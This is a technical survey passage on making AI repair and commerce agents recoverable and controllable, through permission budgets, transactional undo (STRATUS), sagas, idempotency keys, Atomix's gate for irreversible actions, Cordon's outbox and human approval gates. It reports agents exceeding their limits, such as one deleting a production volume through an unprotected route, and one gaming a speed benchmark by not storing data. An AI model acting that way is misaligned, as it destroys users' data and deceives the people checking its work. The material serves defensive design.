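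### Gaps in the rules and repairs they prevent

A safeguard on one route to an action often leaves another route open. When PocketOS's agent deleted a volume on Railway, Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older interface that the agent called deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface, but it still does not cover commands run inside the database. In a post on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with such a command asked for the same help PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume itself.

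Policy checks have the same weakness if the connector does not recognise a command. Millstone and colleagues therefore recommend denying anything the connector cannot translate, or governing it separately. A general command line allows too many possible commands to catalogue completely, so a small set of specific tools gives engineers firmer limits.

But small sets of tools can also prevent repairs. In the hotel case described earlier, the databases had no disks because a storage class was missing. Storage classes in Kubernetes belong to the whole cluster, so an agent with permission to change only the hotel application could have found the fault but not corrected it. The outage would have lasted until someone with wider access fixed it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

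Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving an agent a small set of permissions and letting it borrow more for a limited time, up to a boundary its owner sets in advance. Each borrowed permission would count against a budget. In their example, permission to read counts as 1, to write as 3 and to administer as 9, and these numbers rise as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The model would receive the numbers while planning, so it could choose a route that uses less of the budget or give back permissions it no longer needed. An independent program would enforce the limits even if the model did not use the numbers.

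The researchers have not tested how well this works. Their guarantees also exclude credentials missing from the declared system, so they would not cover a token left in an unrelated file, like the one at PocketOS.

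## Restoring the system after a failed repair

An agent that repairs services must have permission to change them, and some of its changes will make things worse. The next attempt then has to fix both the original fault and the damage. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues gave STRATUS, their team of repair agents, a rule called Transactional No-Regression. STRATUS keeps a repair only if the system is measurably no worse afterwards. Otherwise it puts the system back as it was.

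### A repair as a transaction

The rule needs a number for how bad the situation is. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state *s* as a weighted sum:

µ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of violated service-level agreements (promises to customers about things like response times), and |L| is the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. If the whole system is down, its severity is infinite. The weights need only be positive, so the operator must decide how many alerts are as bad as one lost machine. If an alert has a weight of 1, a violation 2 and a lost machine 3, a shop with four alerts, one violation and two lost machines has a severity of 4 + 2 + 6 = 12.

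The rule assumes that only one agent at a time can change the system, that an undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each repair plan has a maximum length, which STRATUS sets at 20 commands. Chen and colleagues chose that number after trying several limits on an agent's total steps. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved no problems within three steps and 53.5% within ten, and the gains levelled off after 15.

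STRATUS treats each repair plan as a transaction:

1. It records the state of the system before the first command.
2. It runs the commands in order.
3. It compares the severity before and after. If the system is still running and its severity is no higher than before, STRATUS commits the repair, which means that the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

### What the rule guarantees

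STRATUS guarantees that the severity between transactions never exceeds what it was when STRATUS first detected the failure. Chen and colleagues prove this by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that no step can break it.

At the start, the severity is *b* by definition. Suppose the severity is at most *b* in some state between transactions. The next such state can come about in three ways. If an agent only reads, the system does not change, so the severity stays the same. If a repair commits, the severity is no higher than it was before the repair. If STRATUS undoes the repair, the system returns to its earlier state. In all three cases the severity is still at most *b*, so the guarantee holds after every step.

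The proof does not account for changes that come from outside STRATUS. While an agent reads the logs, customers keep arriving and a second disk may fail, so the severity can rise even if the agent changes nothing. The proof therefore guarantees only that STRATUS itself will not raise the severity. It does not guarantee improvement either, because a repair that leaves the severity unchanged will still commit, along with any side effects that the severity score does not measure.

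Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with several repairs. In one, the agent takes a machine out of use. It stops Kubernetes from placing new pods there, evicts the existing ones and then adjusts the number of replicas. The severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair and ends at 9. The repair commits because the final severity is lower than the starting severity.

In another example, the agent shuts down every copy of a service, switches the service to a bad image (the packaged program that each copy runs) and starts three copies. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and the severity returns to 15.

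If severity is measured only before and after each repair, the first repair lowered it from 12 to 9 and the second left it at 15. STRATUS's guarantee covers only what its other agents can observe between transactions, so it excludes the intermediate severities of 18, 24 and 30. Customers are still exposed to those intermediate states. During the second repair, they would have found a service with no running copies and then one with three broken copies. Undoing the repair restores the configuration, but it does not recover the orders those customers abandoned.

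The rule also doesn't limit how severe the problem can get during a repair. The 20-command limit shortens periods of greater severity, but a single command can take a long time, and because STRATUS can retry nine times, customers can experience as many as ten of these periods for one fault.

### How the undo works

Kubernetes makes this kind of undo fairly easy because engineers control it by declaring a desired state. To reverse a change, STRATUS only has to resubmit the old declaration, and the controllers return the system to the state it describes.

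STRATUS keeps the old declarations on a stack, a list from which a program always removes the newest entry first. Each entry holds the command, the type of object it affected and that object's earlier state. If the agent deletes a pod and then changes the settings of the hotel site's location service twice, the undo agent reverses the second change, then the first, and then restores the pod. The order matters because the state saved before the second change includes the first change. If the undo agent restored that state last, the first change would survive.

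This method restores only the objects that the agent touched, not the whole cluster. The undo agent works through the stack mechanically, although Chen and colleagues were exploring a version in which a language model could choose to undo only some of the changes.

STRATUS refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file, the tool moves the file to a backup volume instead. The undo can move it back if the backup volume has room and nobody has cleared it.

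### Whether undoing helps

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how much undoing failed repairs helps STRATUS by removing parts of the system and running it with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
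| One attempt only | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Compared with a single attempt, retrying from wherever the last attempt ended solved only one more problem, while retrying from a restored system solved seven more. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of problems and at least five times in more than 30%.

This result is now dated, and it comes from a small test in which each problem accounts for almost eight percentage points. The 69.2% also comes from the most favourable setting. When Chen and colleagues raised the model's randomness above zero, STRATUS solved between 33% and 56% of the same problems. The test measured how many faults STRATUS repaired, but not how often an undo restored the earlier state exactly, which the guarantee depends on.

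STRATUS solved half of the 18 ITBench repair problems both with and without the undo, compared with 11.1% when it had only one attempt. It solved eight of these problems by restarting pods, and a restart seldom leaves damage for an undo to remove. Many of the agent's other mistakes, such as naming an image that did not exist, were easy for it to notice and correct on the next attempt. Chen and colleagues argue that the undo would still remove side effects that do not trigger an alert, but ITBench mainly checks alerts, so it could not show this.

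Results with a newer model are a better guide to how useful the design is now. In SREGym, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of problems in the quiet system, the highest share of any agent. Clark and colleagues credit the undo and retries, but they did not test STRATUS without these features, and Claude Code did almost as well without STRATUS's transactions. When the system was disturbed, STRATUS fell well behind Claude Code. The gap was largest on the 13 new kinds of problem, where STRATUS repaired 30.8% and Claude Code 76.9%.

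STRATUS often ran out of time in these runs, but disturbances can also distort a comparison of severity before and after a repair. If an unrelated pod crashes during a good repair, the severity score may rise and STRATUS may undo the repair. If a disturbance ends during a useless repair, the score falls and the repair looks like an improvement. SREGym's disturbances lasted two minutes each, so they could easily begin or end within a single repair. Waiting and measuring again would reduce this error but would leave a bad repair in place for longer.

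### What the severity score misses

Total severity can fall while something important gets worse. With the weights used above, a shop with four alerts, one violated agreement and two lost machines has a severity of 12. Suppose a repair brings both machines back and leaves one alert, but the shop is now violating four agreements. The severity is 1 + 8 = 9, so the repair commits, although the shop is violating three more agreements with its customers than before.

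The score also doesn't measure lost data. If a database's disk is full, an agent could free space by deleting old orders. The alert would clear, customers could buy again and every machine would be healthy. If the command got past STRATUS's filter, STRATUS would keep this repair under its rule.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in software development. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The test used predictable values, so the program regenerated them when needed.

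Krentsel and colleagues trace such failures to two gaps, one between the written requirements and what people actually want, and one between the test conditions and the real world. A formal proof closes neither gap, because it only establishes that a program meets the written requirements under the stated conditions. The proof for STRATUS, for example, shows that if its assumptions hold, STRATUS's own repairs will not leave the severity higher than it was when STRATUS detected the failure. It cannot show that the severity includes everything the shop's owner cares about. Adding a check that the number of stored orders has not fallen would catch the deletion above, but someone has to think of each such check.

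### Restoring data as well as settings

The assumption that a repair can be undone exactly is hardest to meet for the data inside applications. A Kubernetes declaration specifies how many copies of a database should run and which disk they use, but not which orders the database contains. If a faulty repair makes an online shop write wrong prices into its database for ten minutes, restoring the old declaration does not correct them. Chen and colleagues name application data and interactions with outside systems as the main practical limits of their undo.

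*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the undo to some of this data. The system runs the agent's own commands in a sandbox and sends the agent's calls to remote services through a proxy, a program that can inspect and alter each call. To save a restore point, Planarian waits for current calls to finish, freezes the sandbox and copies what has changed in its files and running programs. It also records how many remote calls the agent has made. To go back, it reverses the remote calls made since that point, newest first, and restores the sandbox.

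The proxy prepares to undo each database change before it happens. It turns one command into three, which the database accepts or cancels together. The first saves the rows that are about to change, the second makes the change, and the third records which rows it affected. Planarian can then put back altered or deleted rows and remove new ones. The proxy rejects any request it cannot make reversible. In tests on system and database administration, this process added only 1 to 3% to task time.

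The prototype handles database commands, and each further type of service would need its own rules. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can read or change, which would rarely be true of a shop's live database. Suppose an agent changes the price of a lamp, a customer buys one, and the agent then rolls back. If the price and the stock level are in the same row, restoring the saved row would also restore the old stock level, and the shop would offer a lamp that it has already sold.

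An undo can also fail partway. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) list this as a separate class of fault, although their experiments concentrate on an earlier one, in which a change succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with the fault, to separate skill at the task from skill at recovery. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault, but recovered from it in only 46.7% of those tasks.

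For STRATUS, a lost confirmation during an undo is less serious, because submitting the same Kubernetes declaration twice has the same effect as submitting it once. Actions that reverse changes in other services may not be idempotent in this way, so an interrupted undo can itself cause damage.

The agent's context also has to match the restored system. The agent may rely on changes that no longer exist if the record of the run still lists them, but it may repeat the same mistake if the undo erases that record. Planarian keeps the record and adds a note about the rollback, along with the results of earlier attempts. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the context and the environment and keeps a separate memory of what failed. Either method can pass on a wrong diagnosis, as STRATUS did in the hotel case when its summary still named Consul as the cause after the undo.

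Restoring a system can succeed technically and still reverse a change that should have been kept. For example, if an engineer withdraws an agent's access to a database during a repair, restoring the earlier settings may give that access back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns of this danger and found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back. *DART* (2026) also distinguishes rollbacks that are possible from those that still make sense in the task.

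### Undoing one change among many

STRATUS assumes that only one writer changes the system at a time, but it can enforce this only among its own agents. If an engineer corrects a service's memory limit while STRATUS is changing its image, and the repair then fails, restoring the saved declaration can erase the engineer's correction.

*Tracking State Footprints* proposes giving every task an identifier, which each affected system would record with the task's reads and writes. An orchestrator could then undo only the failed task's changes and any later work that relied on them. Databases, web services and other tools would all have to support the same identifiers. The paper points out that incident response has nothing like the version control programmers use to stage and reverse changes. It leaves open when an orchestrator should roll back and when it should let an agent repair the partial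 result.

If a system allows staging, an agent can avoid exposing users to a half-finished repair. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's changes in a transaction until they pass a check. In 15 trials on prepared sequences of file changes, the system discarded a failed transaction in a median of about four milliseconds. But staging cannot undo a change that has already taken effect, and many repairs must take effect before anyone can tell whether they work.

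Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoAgent* that an agent cannot try out a repair on a private copy of a live Kubernetes cluster and merge it later, because there is only one live system and the agent has to see how it responds. Locks, described in the earlier section on conflicting agents, can coordinate several writers, but an agent may hold a lock for minutes while its model works. CoAgent lets the agents proceed without waiting for one another and corrects conflicts afterwards.

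Lyu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two agents. Agent A must find and correct every service with a wrong image. Agent B must prepare a trial version of one of these services with the same image as the original. B copied the image before A corrected it, and A listed the services to correct before the trial version existed. Both agents reported success, but the trial version had the wrong image. It was not yet running, so it raised no alert, and a severity score would not have detected the error either.

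CoAgent fixes the agents' order at the start, in this example A before B. When A changes something that B has already read, CoAgent notifies B, which decides whether its own work needs correcting. Here, B changed one setting and kept the rest. The two tasks took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other.

When two agents' changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later agent's change, applies the earlier agent's, and then either reapplies the undone change or asks the later agent whether to retry. This is possible because every tool that changes the system first saves what it needs to undo that change.

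Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, five in office software and five on a Kubernetes cluster, with ten trials of each. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, but its results were correct about 5% less often. In those failures, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Without coordination, 13% of trials ended correctly. Conventional locks saved almost no time, because the agents often blocked each other and one had to start again.

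Unlike STRATUS, CoAgent aims for a result that the agents could have reached by working one after the other. If one of them makes a harmful repair, the harm remains, so a system with several repair agents would still need a check like the severity score. CoAgent also depends on every change going through its tools, so an engineer who types a command directly can still cause a conflict. Once an agent has finished, CoAgent deletes the information it saved for reversing that agent's changes, so it cannot undo a mistake discovered later. Before an agent takes an action that no tool can reverse, such as sending an email, CoAgent makes it wait until every agent ahead of it in the order has finished.

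## Reversing business transactions and holding back irreversible actions

When an agent breaks a service's settings, engineers can often restore the old ones. A customer's order is harder to reverse because its effects reach other people. The bank has moved money, the courier has reserved space in a van and the customer has read an email. The shop has to either offset each effect with a new action or delay the action that causes it until the rest of the order is certain.

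### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga in 1987, for database work that takes too long to run as one transaction. A saga splits the work into steps that each take effect separately, and pairs every step with a compensation. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the steps as T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations as C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the program runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

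which offsets the finished steps in reverse order. The lamp order has four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the lamp | Release the lamp |
| 2 | Charge £40 | Refund £40 |
| 3 | Book the courier | Cancel the booking |
| 4 | Send the confirmation email | None |

Suppose the courier has no van. Step 3 fails, so the program refunds the card (C₂) and then releases the lamp (C₁). If it released the lamp first and the refund then failed, the customer would have paid for a lamp that the shop might already have sold to someone else. Even when the saga completes both reversals, the customer's statement still shows a charge and a refund.

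The fixed workflow sends the email last, but an agent that chooses the order of its steps may send it right after charging the customer. If the courier step then fails, the saga can return the money and the lamp but cannot recall the email. A second email can correct the first, but the customer may already have arranged to be at home on Friday.

An older method, two-phase commit, avoids half-finished orders. Every service prepares its step and waits for a joint decision, so all the steps take effect or none do. Chang and Geng prefer sagas for agents because two-phase commit needs more coordination and can leave services blocked while the outcome is uncertain. With a saga, however, other programs and customers can see an order before it is complete.

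### When the reply gets lost

When step j fails, a saga starts compensating with Cⱼ₋₁, on the assumption that step j had no effect. However, a step that times out may have taken effect. If the payment service charged the card but its reply was lost, the program would release the lamp and keep the customer's £40. If the program retried the charge instead, the customer might pay £80.

The usual protection is the unique token described in the first section, often called an idempotency key. If the program repeats the charge with the same key, the payment service returns its stored response and does not charge the card again.

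With an agent, this works only if the retry carries the same key as the first tool call. If the model made up a new key for each call, the retry would look like a new charge. Ordinary code should therefore derive the key from the purpose of the action, such as "charge for order 1842". *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule by keeping one key for all attempts at the same operation.

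They also point out two limits. Keys expire, and after that a retry is as risky as it would be without a key, which could affect an agent that resumes an order after a long pause. The stored result can also be out of date, so the service may still report that a payment succeeded after someone has refunded it.

The program around the agent can crash after sending a request but before recording the result. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records each intended action before sending it. After a restart, the system keeps any sent call with no confirmed result marked as unknown. It does not resend the call, and it asks the service for a receipt only if the service supports such a query.

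### Recovery without a key

Some services accept no keys. For these, Zhu and colleagues keep a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far. After a charge times out, there are three:

- The request never arrived.
- The service charged the card.
- The request is still waiting and will charge the card later.

The program may take an action only if it is safe in every situation that has not been ruled out. A second charge would be wrong in two of the three, so the program blocks it, however unlikely those two are. The program can query the payment service. If the service reports a charge, the order can continue. If it reports no charge, the request may still be waiting, or the service may be slow to show new charges.

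If the payment service guarantees that it settles every request within two minutes and shows the result immediately, the program can wait two minutes and check again. If there is still no charge, the request has failed and the program can safely send a new one. Without this guarantee, the program can continue with steps that don't depend on the payment, then hand the order to a person, along with a record of what is and isn't known.

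If the program doesn't know whether a charge went through, issuing a refund does not resolve the uncertainty. If the charge is still pending, the refund may fail because there is nothing to return, and the charge may then go through. The reply to the refund request can also get lost, leaving the program unsure whether the refund succeeded. The program therefore checks the outcome of a compensating action, such as a refund, in the same way as any other action.

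Zhu and colleagues first tested this without language models, on 20 invented scenarios with 37 possible hidden outcomes. A planner that searched several moves ahead safely completed 28 of the 37, as did each of three simpler methods that used the same safety check. Stopping immediately completed two. The planner saved four units of imaginary fees compared with one set of fixed rules, but took 9.5 seconds of computing rather than 0.14. In these scenarios, a shop would have gained little from anything more elaborate than the safety check and sensible rules about when to ask and when to wait.

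The second test used two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 of the hidden outcomes each. Given only the evidence, they safely completed 9 of 58 runs, and the safety check rejected 317 unsafe proposals. When they also received the planner's suggestion for the next step, they safely completed 30 runs, and the check rejected 123 proposals. Showing these models the evidence was therefore not enough to make them act on it. Advice from simple rules might have helped as much as the planner's, but this was not tested.

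Both tests used simulated services. The program also received a complete list of how each service might behave, including on future attempts, and a real payment company publishes far less than that. If the list omits a possibility, an action can pass the check and still charge the customer twice.

### Who writes the compensations

In a fixed workflow, an engineer writes compensating steps, such as refunds, in advance. An agent may choose a sequence of actions that nobody anticipated, so the system has to work out the compensations while the agent runs. SagaLLM uses a language model for much of this work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) relies more on ordinary code that works from a log.

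SagaLLM's model drafts a plan. According to Perera and colleagues, a person validates the plan and a model then turns it into code, with a compensation for every step. The model also decides which details each compensation needs, such as the number of the booking to cancel. SagaLLM records the data, the operations and the model's reasons for them, and the dependencies between steps. When something fails, it uses the dependencies to find which other steps to compensate. Separate agents check the results, because Chang and Geng do not trust a model to find its own errors. But a wrong compensation can go unnoticed until a step fails, and running it then does further damage.

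RAC intercepts every tool call and records its inputs and result in a persistent log. If a call fails for what looks like a temporary reason, RAC retries it. If retrying does not work, it asks a model for another tool that could do the job. As a last resort, it rolls back everything by reading the log in reverse and calling each action's compensation with the recorded details. It then adds a report to the agent's context. Because the log records what the agent did, the method works for any sequence of actions the agent chooses.

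RAC still needs a way to identify which action offsets another. A developer can list the pairs, or the team that runs a tool can name the compensating action in the tool's MCP description, where any agent can find it. The description of a flight-booking tool, for example, would name the cancellation tool. If neither source is available, RAC uses a model to identify the compensating action.

If RAC finds no compensating action, it treats the original action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite, and raising an error for each would interrupt normal work. But the rule also treats a confirmation email as harmless, so a rollback can finish without any warning about it. The published algorithm also retries failed calls without checking for an idempotency key, so a lost reply from the payment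 service could lead to a second charge.

### How SagaLLM and RAC performed

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems, including a Thanksgiving dinner with several travellers and a wedding where a traffic alert disrupts the arrangements. They report that models working alone often lost track of constraints when circumstances changed, and that SagaLLM's plans stayed more consistent. These tests provide better evidence about revising plans than about reversing payments on live services.

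Perera and colleagues compared SagaLLM and RAC, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three runs of each problem. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, both systems scored 97 to 100%, but the benchmark also counts a clean refusal as a success. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% but completed only 2% of the work, while RAC completed 99%.

One task that Perera and colleagues added resembles the failed lamp order. The agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two runs out of three, SagaLLM in one and a plain agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs, which Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucinations. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but a log did not make even this short rollback dependable.

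SagaLLM had more trouble with failures that the task description did not mention. In one scheduling problem with a permanent machine failure, Perera and colleagues removed the limits on tokens and attempts. SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. In a real shop, each compensation would be a write action, so a system that compensates also needs limits on how often it does so.

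The comparison has several weaknesses. SagaLLM's published code did not run properly, and Perera and colleagues repaired it after its developers did not reply. In most of the tests, RAC also used a model to generate the compensation pairs, so the results do not show how much a shop gains when people write the pairs. Most of RAC's developers work for WSO2, the software company that publishes it.

### How Atomix holds an action back

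SagaLLM and RAC repair damage after a failure. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that also decides when an action may take effect. Engineers write a short adapter for each tool, through which every call to the tool must pass. The adapter supplies an idempotency key, names what the call reads or changes, and assigns its effect to a class:

| Class of effect | Example | When the tool runs | If Atomix cancels the transaction |
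|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a database entry | Immediately | The compensation runs |
| Reversible at a cost | Booking a hotel with a cancellation fee | Immediately | The compensation runs, but the fee is lost |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards the call |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards the call |

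In the lamp order, Atomix would send the reservation, the charge and the courier booking immediately, so the agent would receive real answers. It would hold the email at the adapter and return a message that the email is queued. If the courier step then failed, Atomix would refund the card, release the lamp and discard the email, so it would no longer matter whether the agent tried to send the email before or after booking the courier.

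Atomix must hold the email until the order is complete. When every call has returned or been cancelled, the program around the agent seals the transaction so that nothing more can be added. If a late read or action arrives after that, Atomix cancels the transaction. Without the seal, Atomix could send the email while another step still had to run.

A sealed transaction may still have to wait for earlier work on the same order. Atomix gives transactions rising numbers, called epochs, and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource. A transaction *T* with the number *e(T)* may commit only if

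frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change

The surrounding program raises a resource's frontier to *e* only after every transaction numbered below *e* that touches the resource has finished.

Suppose transaction 7 is fulfilling order 1842 when another agent starts transaction 8 to change the delivery address. Transaction 8 cannot commit until the order's frontier reaches 8, which can happen only after transaction 7 commits or is cancelled. If transaction 7 changed the order in the meantime, transaction 8 has read outdated information, so Atomix cancels transaction 8 and retries it with the new details. A transaction for another customer and another product does not wait, because it touches different resources.

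The gate holds back an irreversible call, so the agent receives a response before the call has run and cannot use the call's result later in the same transaction. If the next step needs a bank transfer's reference number, for example, the engineers have to end the transaction at the transfer and start another.

Atomix also does not check whether the order makes sense. In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 transactions with invalid content, and Atomix committed all 22. After they added a check written for that task, it committed none. A refund to the wrong customer would also pass through the gate unless the shop wrote such a check.

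### How Atomix performed

The main test simulated retail customer service, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and 30 tasks for each method. Every tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no stray effects, duplicates or unresolved compensations.

In a second test, Mohammadi and colleagues used a real mail and message receiver. They set up 500 transactions that should have been cancelled before an email went out, 100 for each of five reasons, such as a failed tool or a timeout. The test also included 500 valid emails, and every method delivered all of them.

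The table compares Atomix with five alternatives. Checkpoint replay saves the workflow's state and reruns the workflow from that point after a failure. Try-confirm-cancel gives each tool separate commands to prepare, confirm and cancel an action.

| Method | Clean successes at a 30% fault rate | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 |
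| Saga | 7% | 400 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

Two other methods in the first test scored 3% and 7%, so six of the seven alternatives scored between 0 and 7%. Atomix and checkpoint replay were statistically tied, with 17 and 16 successes out of 30. Each completed six out of ten tasks without faults, so the agent's ordinary mistakes probably explain many of the remaining failures.

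Mohammadi and colleagues chose the 30% fault rate as a stress test, not as an estimate of production fault rates. The results also depend on the kind of fault. When faults came in bursts and affected about 12% of calls, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks and the unprotected agent in 60%, a difference of two tasks. When the only fault was a duplicated request, the unprotected agent did slightly better than Atomix. Atomix helped most with lost replies, where a call takes effect but returns an error. When this happened to 10% of calls, Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 57% for checkpoint replay and 30% without protection.

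In the email test, Atomix sent no invalid emails. Checkpoint replay sent 200 because running a workflow again can repeat its irreversible actions, and the saga sent 400 because it acts only after the email has gone. Try-confirm-cancel and the method with locks also sent none, but only after their adapters had been written specifically for email. Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that this takes about 50 lines of code per tool for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the method with locks, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix therefore requires less work from engineers than these two methods, so they are less likely to leave a tool uncovered.

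A third test combined faults, conflicting agents and irreversible confirmations. At the 30% fault rate, Atomix finished 65% of runs cleanly. Three other methods came within three percentage points, while checkpoint replay reached 25% and the saga 24%. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the alternatives rather than testing complete commercial products, and Atomix is a prototype that runs in a single process.

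### Cordon's outbox

*Cordon*, the staging system from the previous section, also holds back actions that would reach outside the company. It places them in an outbox and makes changes to local files in a separate copy. When the task is finished, it checks the actions and file changes together, then releases the actions or discards them. If it crashes during the release, it retries an action that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

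Cordon checks for combinations of steps that break a rule. In one example, an agent investigates an outage, reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records which results the message came from, so it can stop the message even if the agent has reworded the summary. Because no step failed, Atomix would release this message unless somebody had added a suitable check.

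Cordon's developers tested it on 45 workflows designed to break a rule, which they built themselves around the kinds of risk Cordon is meant to catch. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. These results cannot be compared with Atomix's 57%, because Cordon's test measured policy violations and Atomix's measured recovery from faults. When a reviewer approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

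The two systems suit different work. Atomix lets the courier booking go out immediately, so the agent learns whether a van is available. Cordon's outbox is meant to hold outside requests in general, including calls to other companies' services. If it held the booking, the agent would have to finish its plan without knowing whether the courier had accepted. Not knowing the outcome matters little for a chat message, but it would make a lamp order hard to plan.

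### What can still go wrong

A compensation is itself a service call, so it can fail. In RAC's published algorithm, a failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report, so if the refund fails, the lamp stays reserved as well. Atomix marks such a transaction as unresolved and reports it to an operator. In a test where compensations failed 30% of the time, it labelled all 600 transactions correctly. With the labelling switched off, 36 transactions that had left effects behind appeared clean. Staff can use the labels to find customers who are still owed a refund.

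Other people may also act on the first effect before the compensation runs. If the agent reserves the last lamp, another customer sees that it is out of stock and buys one elsewhere. Releasing the lamp ten minutes later does not recover that sale. Atomix keeps its own later transactions from building on an unfinished one, but it cannot control customers, or programs that do not use its adapters.

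The gate also depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the irreversible email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. In practice, the right label can be hard to choose, because one payment tool might handle both card payments that the shop can refund, perhaps at a cost, and bank transfers to strangers, which may be irreversible. A call that bypasses the adapter, like the PocketOS agent's direct request to Railway, has no label.

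Even correct labels do not help if a transaction contains two irreversible actions. Atomix has to release them one after the other, so an email may go out before the bank transfer fails. Only the services could prevent this, by preparing both actions and committing them together, but ordinary email and web services do not offer that. A shop can reduce the risk by allowing only one irreversible action per transaction, or by asking for a person's consent before the first.

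Few published systems attempt any of this. *Always-On Agents* counts 27 works out of 435 with any rollback mechanism, and that figure combines three abilities: correcting the agent's stored information, compensating a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. The survey describes the third as even rarer. It covers research on agents with lasting memory, so the share with rollback could be higher among systems built for orders and payments.

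## When a person must approve or stop an agent

Some actions cannot be adequately compensated for afterward, and a policy check cannot always determine whether one is justified. A company can put these actions behind an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. A gate delays good actions as well as bad ones, and it gives no protection if the person approves every request. Companies therefore have to choose which actions need consent, and make sure that someone can stop the agent during the others.

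### Where a person can step in

The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each write action. Each request shows one change, such as a £40 refund on order 1842. In the lamp shop, every order involves four write actions, so a thousand orders a day would produce 4,000 requests.

Approving a whole plan takes only one decision. An engineer who reads all the commands of a STRATUS repair plan together can notice, for example, that the plan shuts a service down before changing it. But agents often revise a plan as results come in, so ordinary code has to compare each command with the approved list and pause the agent again if one differs. The system may also change after the approval but before the agent acts. In the AWS outage, a program checked that a plan was the newest, then applied it after it had become outdated.

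A person can also review the agent's work afterwards, which suits actions that someone can still undo. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours, which gives customers time to undo them. Later review comes too late for an email, which nobody can undo once it is sent.

When a person has only a stop control, the agent acts without approval, but the person can halt it. This can limit a long series of mistakes, such as ten wrong refunds a minute, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop it.

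### How AWS and Microsoft ask for consent

AWS DevOps Agent investigates failures in customers' AWS systems. Until late August 2026, it could only read those systems. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new write access and quoted AWS's documentation on how it works. Customers have to switch on write access, and an operator must then approve every change.

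Before the agent makes a change, its run pauses and the operator receives an approval request. According to AWS's technical reference page *ApprovalAction*, the operator answers APPROVED or REJECTED, and the answer includes an identifier that links it to the paused call. After an approval, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation on the approved resource.

The customer also gives the agent a role, which caps its permissions. AWS's ready-made policy for this role allows nearly everything except changes to identities and credentials, but the agent can use only the permissions that are also on a list AWS maintains. In Takayama's first test, the agent found that a database had lost the firewall rule that let an application connect, but AWS blocked the repair because adding such rules was not on the list. In the second, the agent proposed restoring a missing network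 route, Takayama pressed Approve, and the application recovered.

Even with approval, the agent will not delete resources such as databases and storage, or change the limits on its own permissions. AWS rules out deletions because it wants operators to make them themselves, with their own credentials.

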